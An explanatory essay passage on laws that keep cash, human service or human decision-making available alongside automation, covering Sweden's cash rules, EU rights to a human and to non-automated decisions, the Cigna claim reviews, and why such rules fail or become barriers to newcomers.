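Laws that require shops to accept cash can keep that option open without making it popular. Federal Reserve surveys found that cash fell from 26% of US consumers' payments in 2019 to 16% in 2023. Most of the country had no such law, and the pandemic sped up the decline, but requiring shops to take cash doesn't make people carry it. Cash use fell earlier in Sweden, where shops can generally refuse cash if they tell customers beforehand. A right to pay in cash is of little use to people who can't withdraw any, and by 2019 the Swedish parliament was worried enough about access to pass a law making the largest banks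 provide cash services.

These laws have several advantages that rules about AI often lack. Everyone can still pay by card, and the $20 comes to only 2 cents for each of the 1,000 customers. Every shop in the city has the same duty, so none loses business to a local rival by complying. And when a cashier refuses a customer's cash, the customer knows at once that the shop has broken the law.

A city could write a similar law for human services, such as one requiring banks and hospitals to provide a human interpreter on request. It would help people who are unhappy with software and place a small burden on those who are happy with it. But interpreters, unlike banknotes, may lose their usefulness after ten years without work, so the city would have to give them enough regular work to stay in practice and help train new ones, much as Sweden had to look after the supply of cash. The law would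 also help people who want to use an interpreter more than people who want to become one, because a few interpreters could cover a whole city if patients seldom asked for them.

### Laws that require a person

The European Union has introduced a guarantee of this kind for financial services bought online. Under a directive that member states had to apply from June 2026, customers can ask to deal with a human before signing a contract if the company uses a chatbot or automated advice. National regulators enforce the rule, which is too recent for good evidence of its effects. A company could comply while making the human slow and difficult to reach.

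Other laws require a human to make the decision. Since 2018, the EU's data protection law has given people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. Data protection authorities and courts enforce it. In one case, a bank refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that producing the score counts as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A company therefore can't always avoid the law by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends.

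Laws that require a human to decide fail when the human decides in name only. Many American states expect a doctor to look at a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time for much medical judgement. A computer program had flagged the claims because the treatment didn't match the diagnosis. Cigna disputed this account and said the process sped up payment for routine tests.

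### Why such rules fail

Undetected AI use threatens nearly all of these arrangements, but some roles are easier to protect than others. ICML could plant a trap because it controlled the papers its reviewers read, whereas the Authors Guild sees only a finished book. Work done in front of others is the easiest to check, which is one reason engine bans hold up better in over-the-board chess than they would in games played from home. A courtroom interpreter can show that she is doing the work herself, but a translator can't show this with a finished page. The translator could translate a few paragraphs while a new client watched, which would prove that she was able to do the work but not that she kept doing it herself.

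Competition from elsewhere weakens these rules most when customers or employers can easily move. New York's cash law is fairly safe because people buy lunch near where they work. The screenwriters' contract is more exposed, since a company can film a different script in another country. A city that banned AI translation would probably lose its translation agencies to a nearby city, leaving its translators no better off. A rule should therefore cover the whole market where people compete, or apply to a service that customers have to use locally.

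People already in a role can turn a rule meant to keep it open into one that keeps newcomers out. Suppose translators persuade a government to let only its 200 registered translators certify contracts, and then make it very hard to register. Their fees would rise and the role would survive, but some clients would go without certification, and a twenty-year-old who wanted to translate would be worse off than before. A rule may be having this effect if practitioners support it but their clients don't, or if it does nothing to train or admit new people. The screenwriters' staffing rule does more for training than a guarantee of higher pay would, and New York's school policy has the advantage that it expires unless the city renews it.

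A human who only signs what AI has decided is the hardest failure to see from outside, because every document looks as it should. An employer could ask for the human's decision before revealing the AI's, set a minimum time for each case, or plant mistakes. Airport security services plant mistakes for X-ray screeners, using software that occasionally adds an image of a weapon to a harmless bag and records whether the screener notices. A translation agency could put a wrong clause into one AI draft in fifty to check whether its translators were reading the drafts. But the translators would still spend their days checking a machine's work, which is the part of the job their clients have already left to them.
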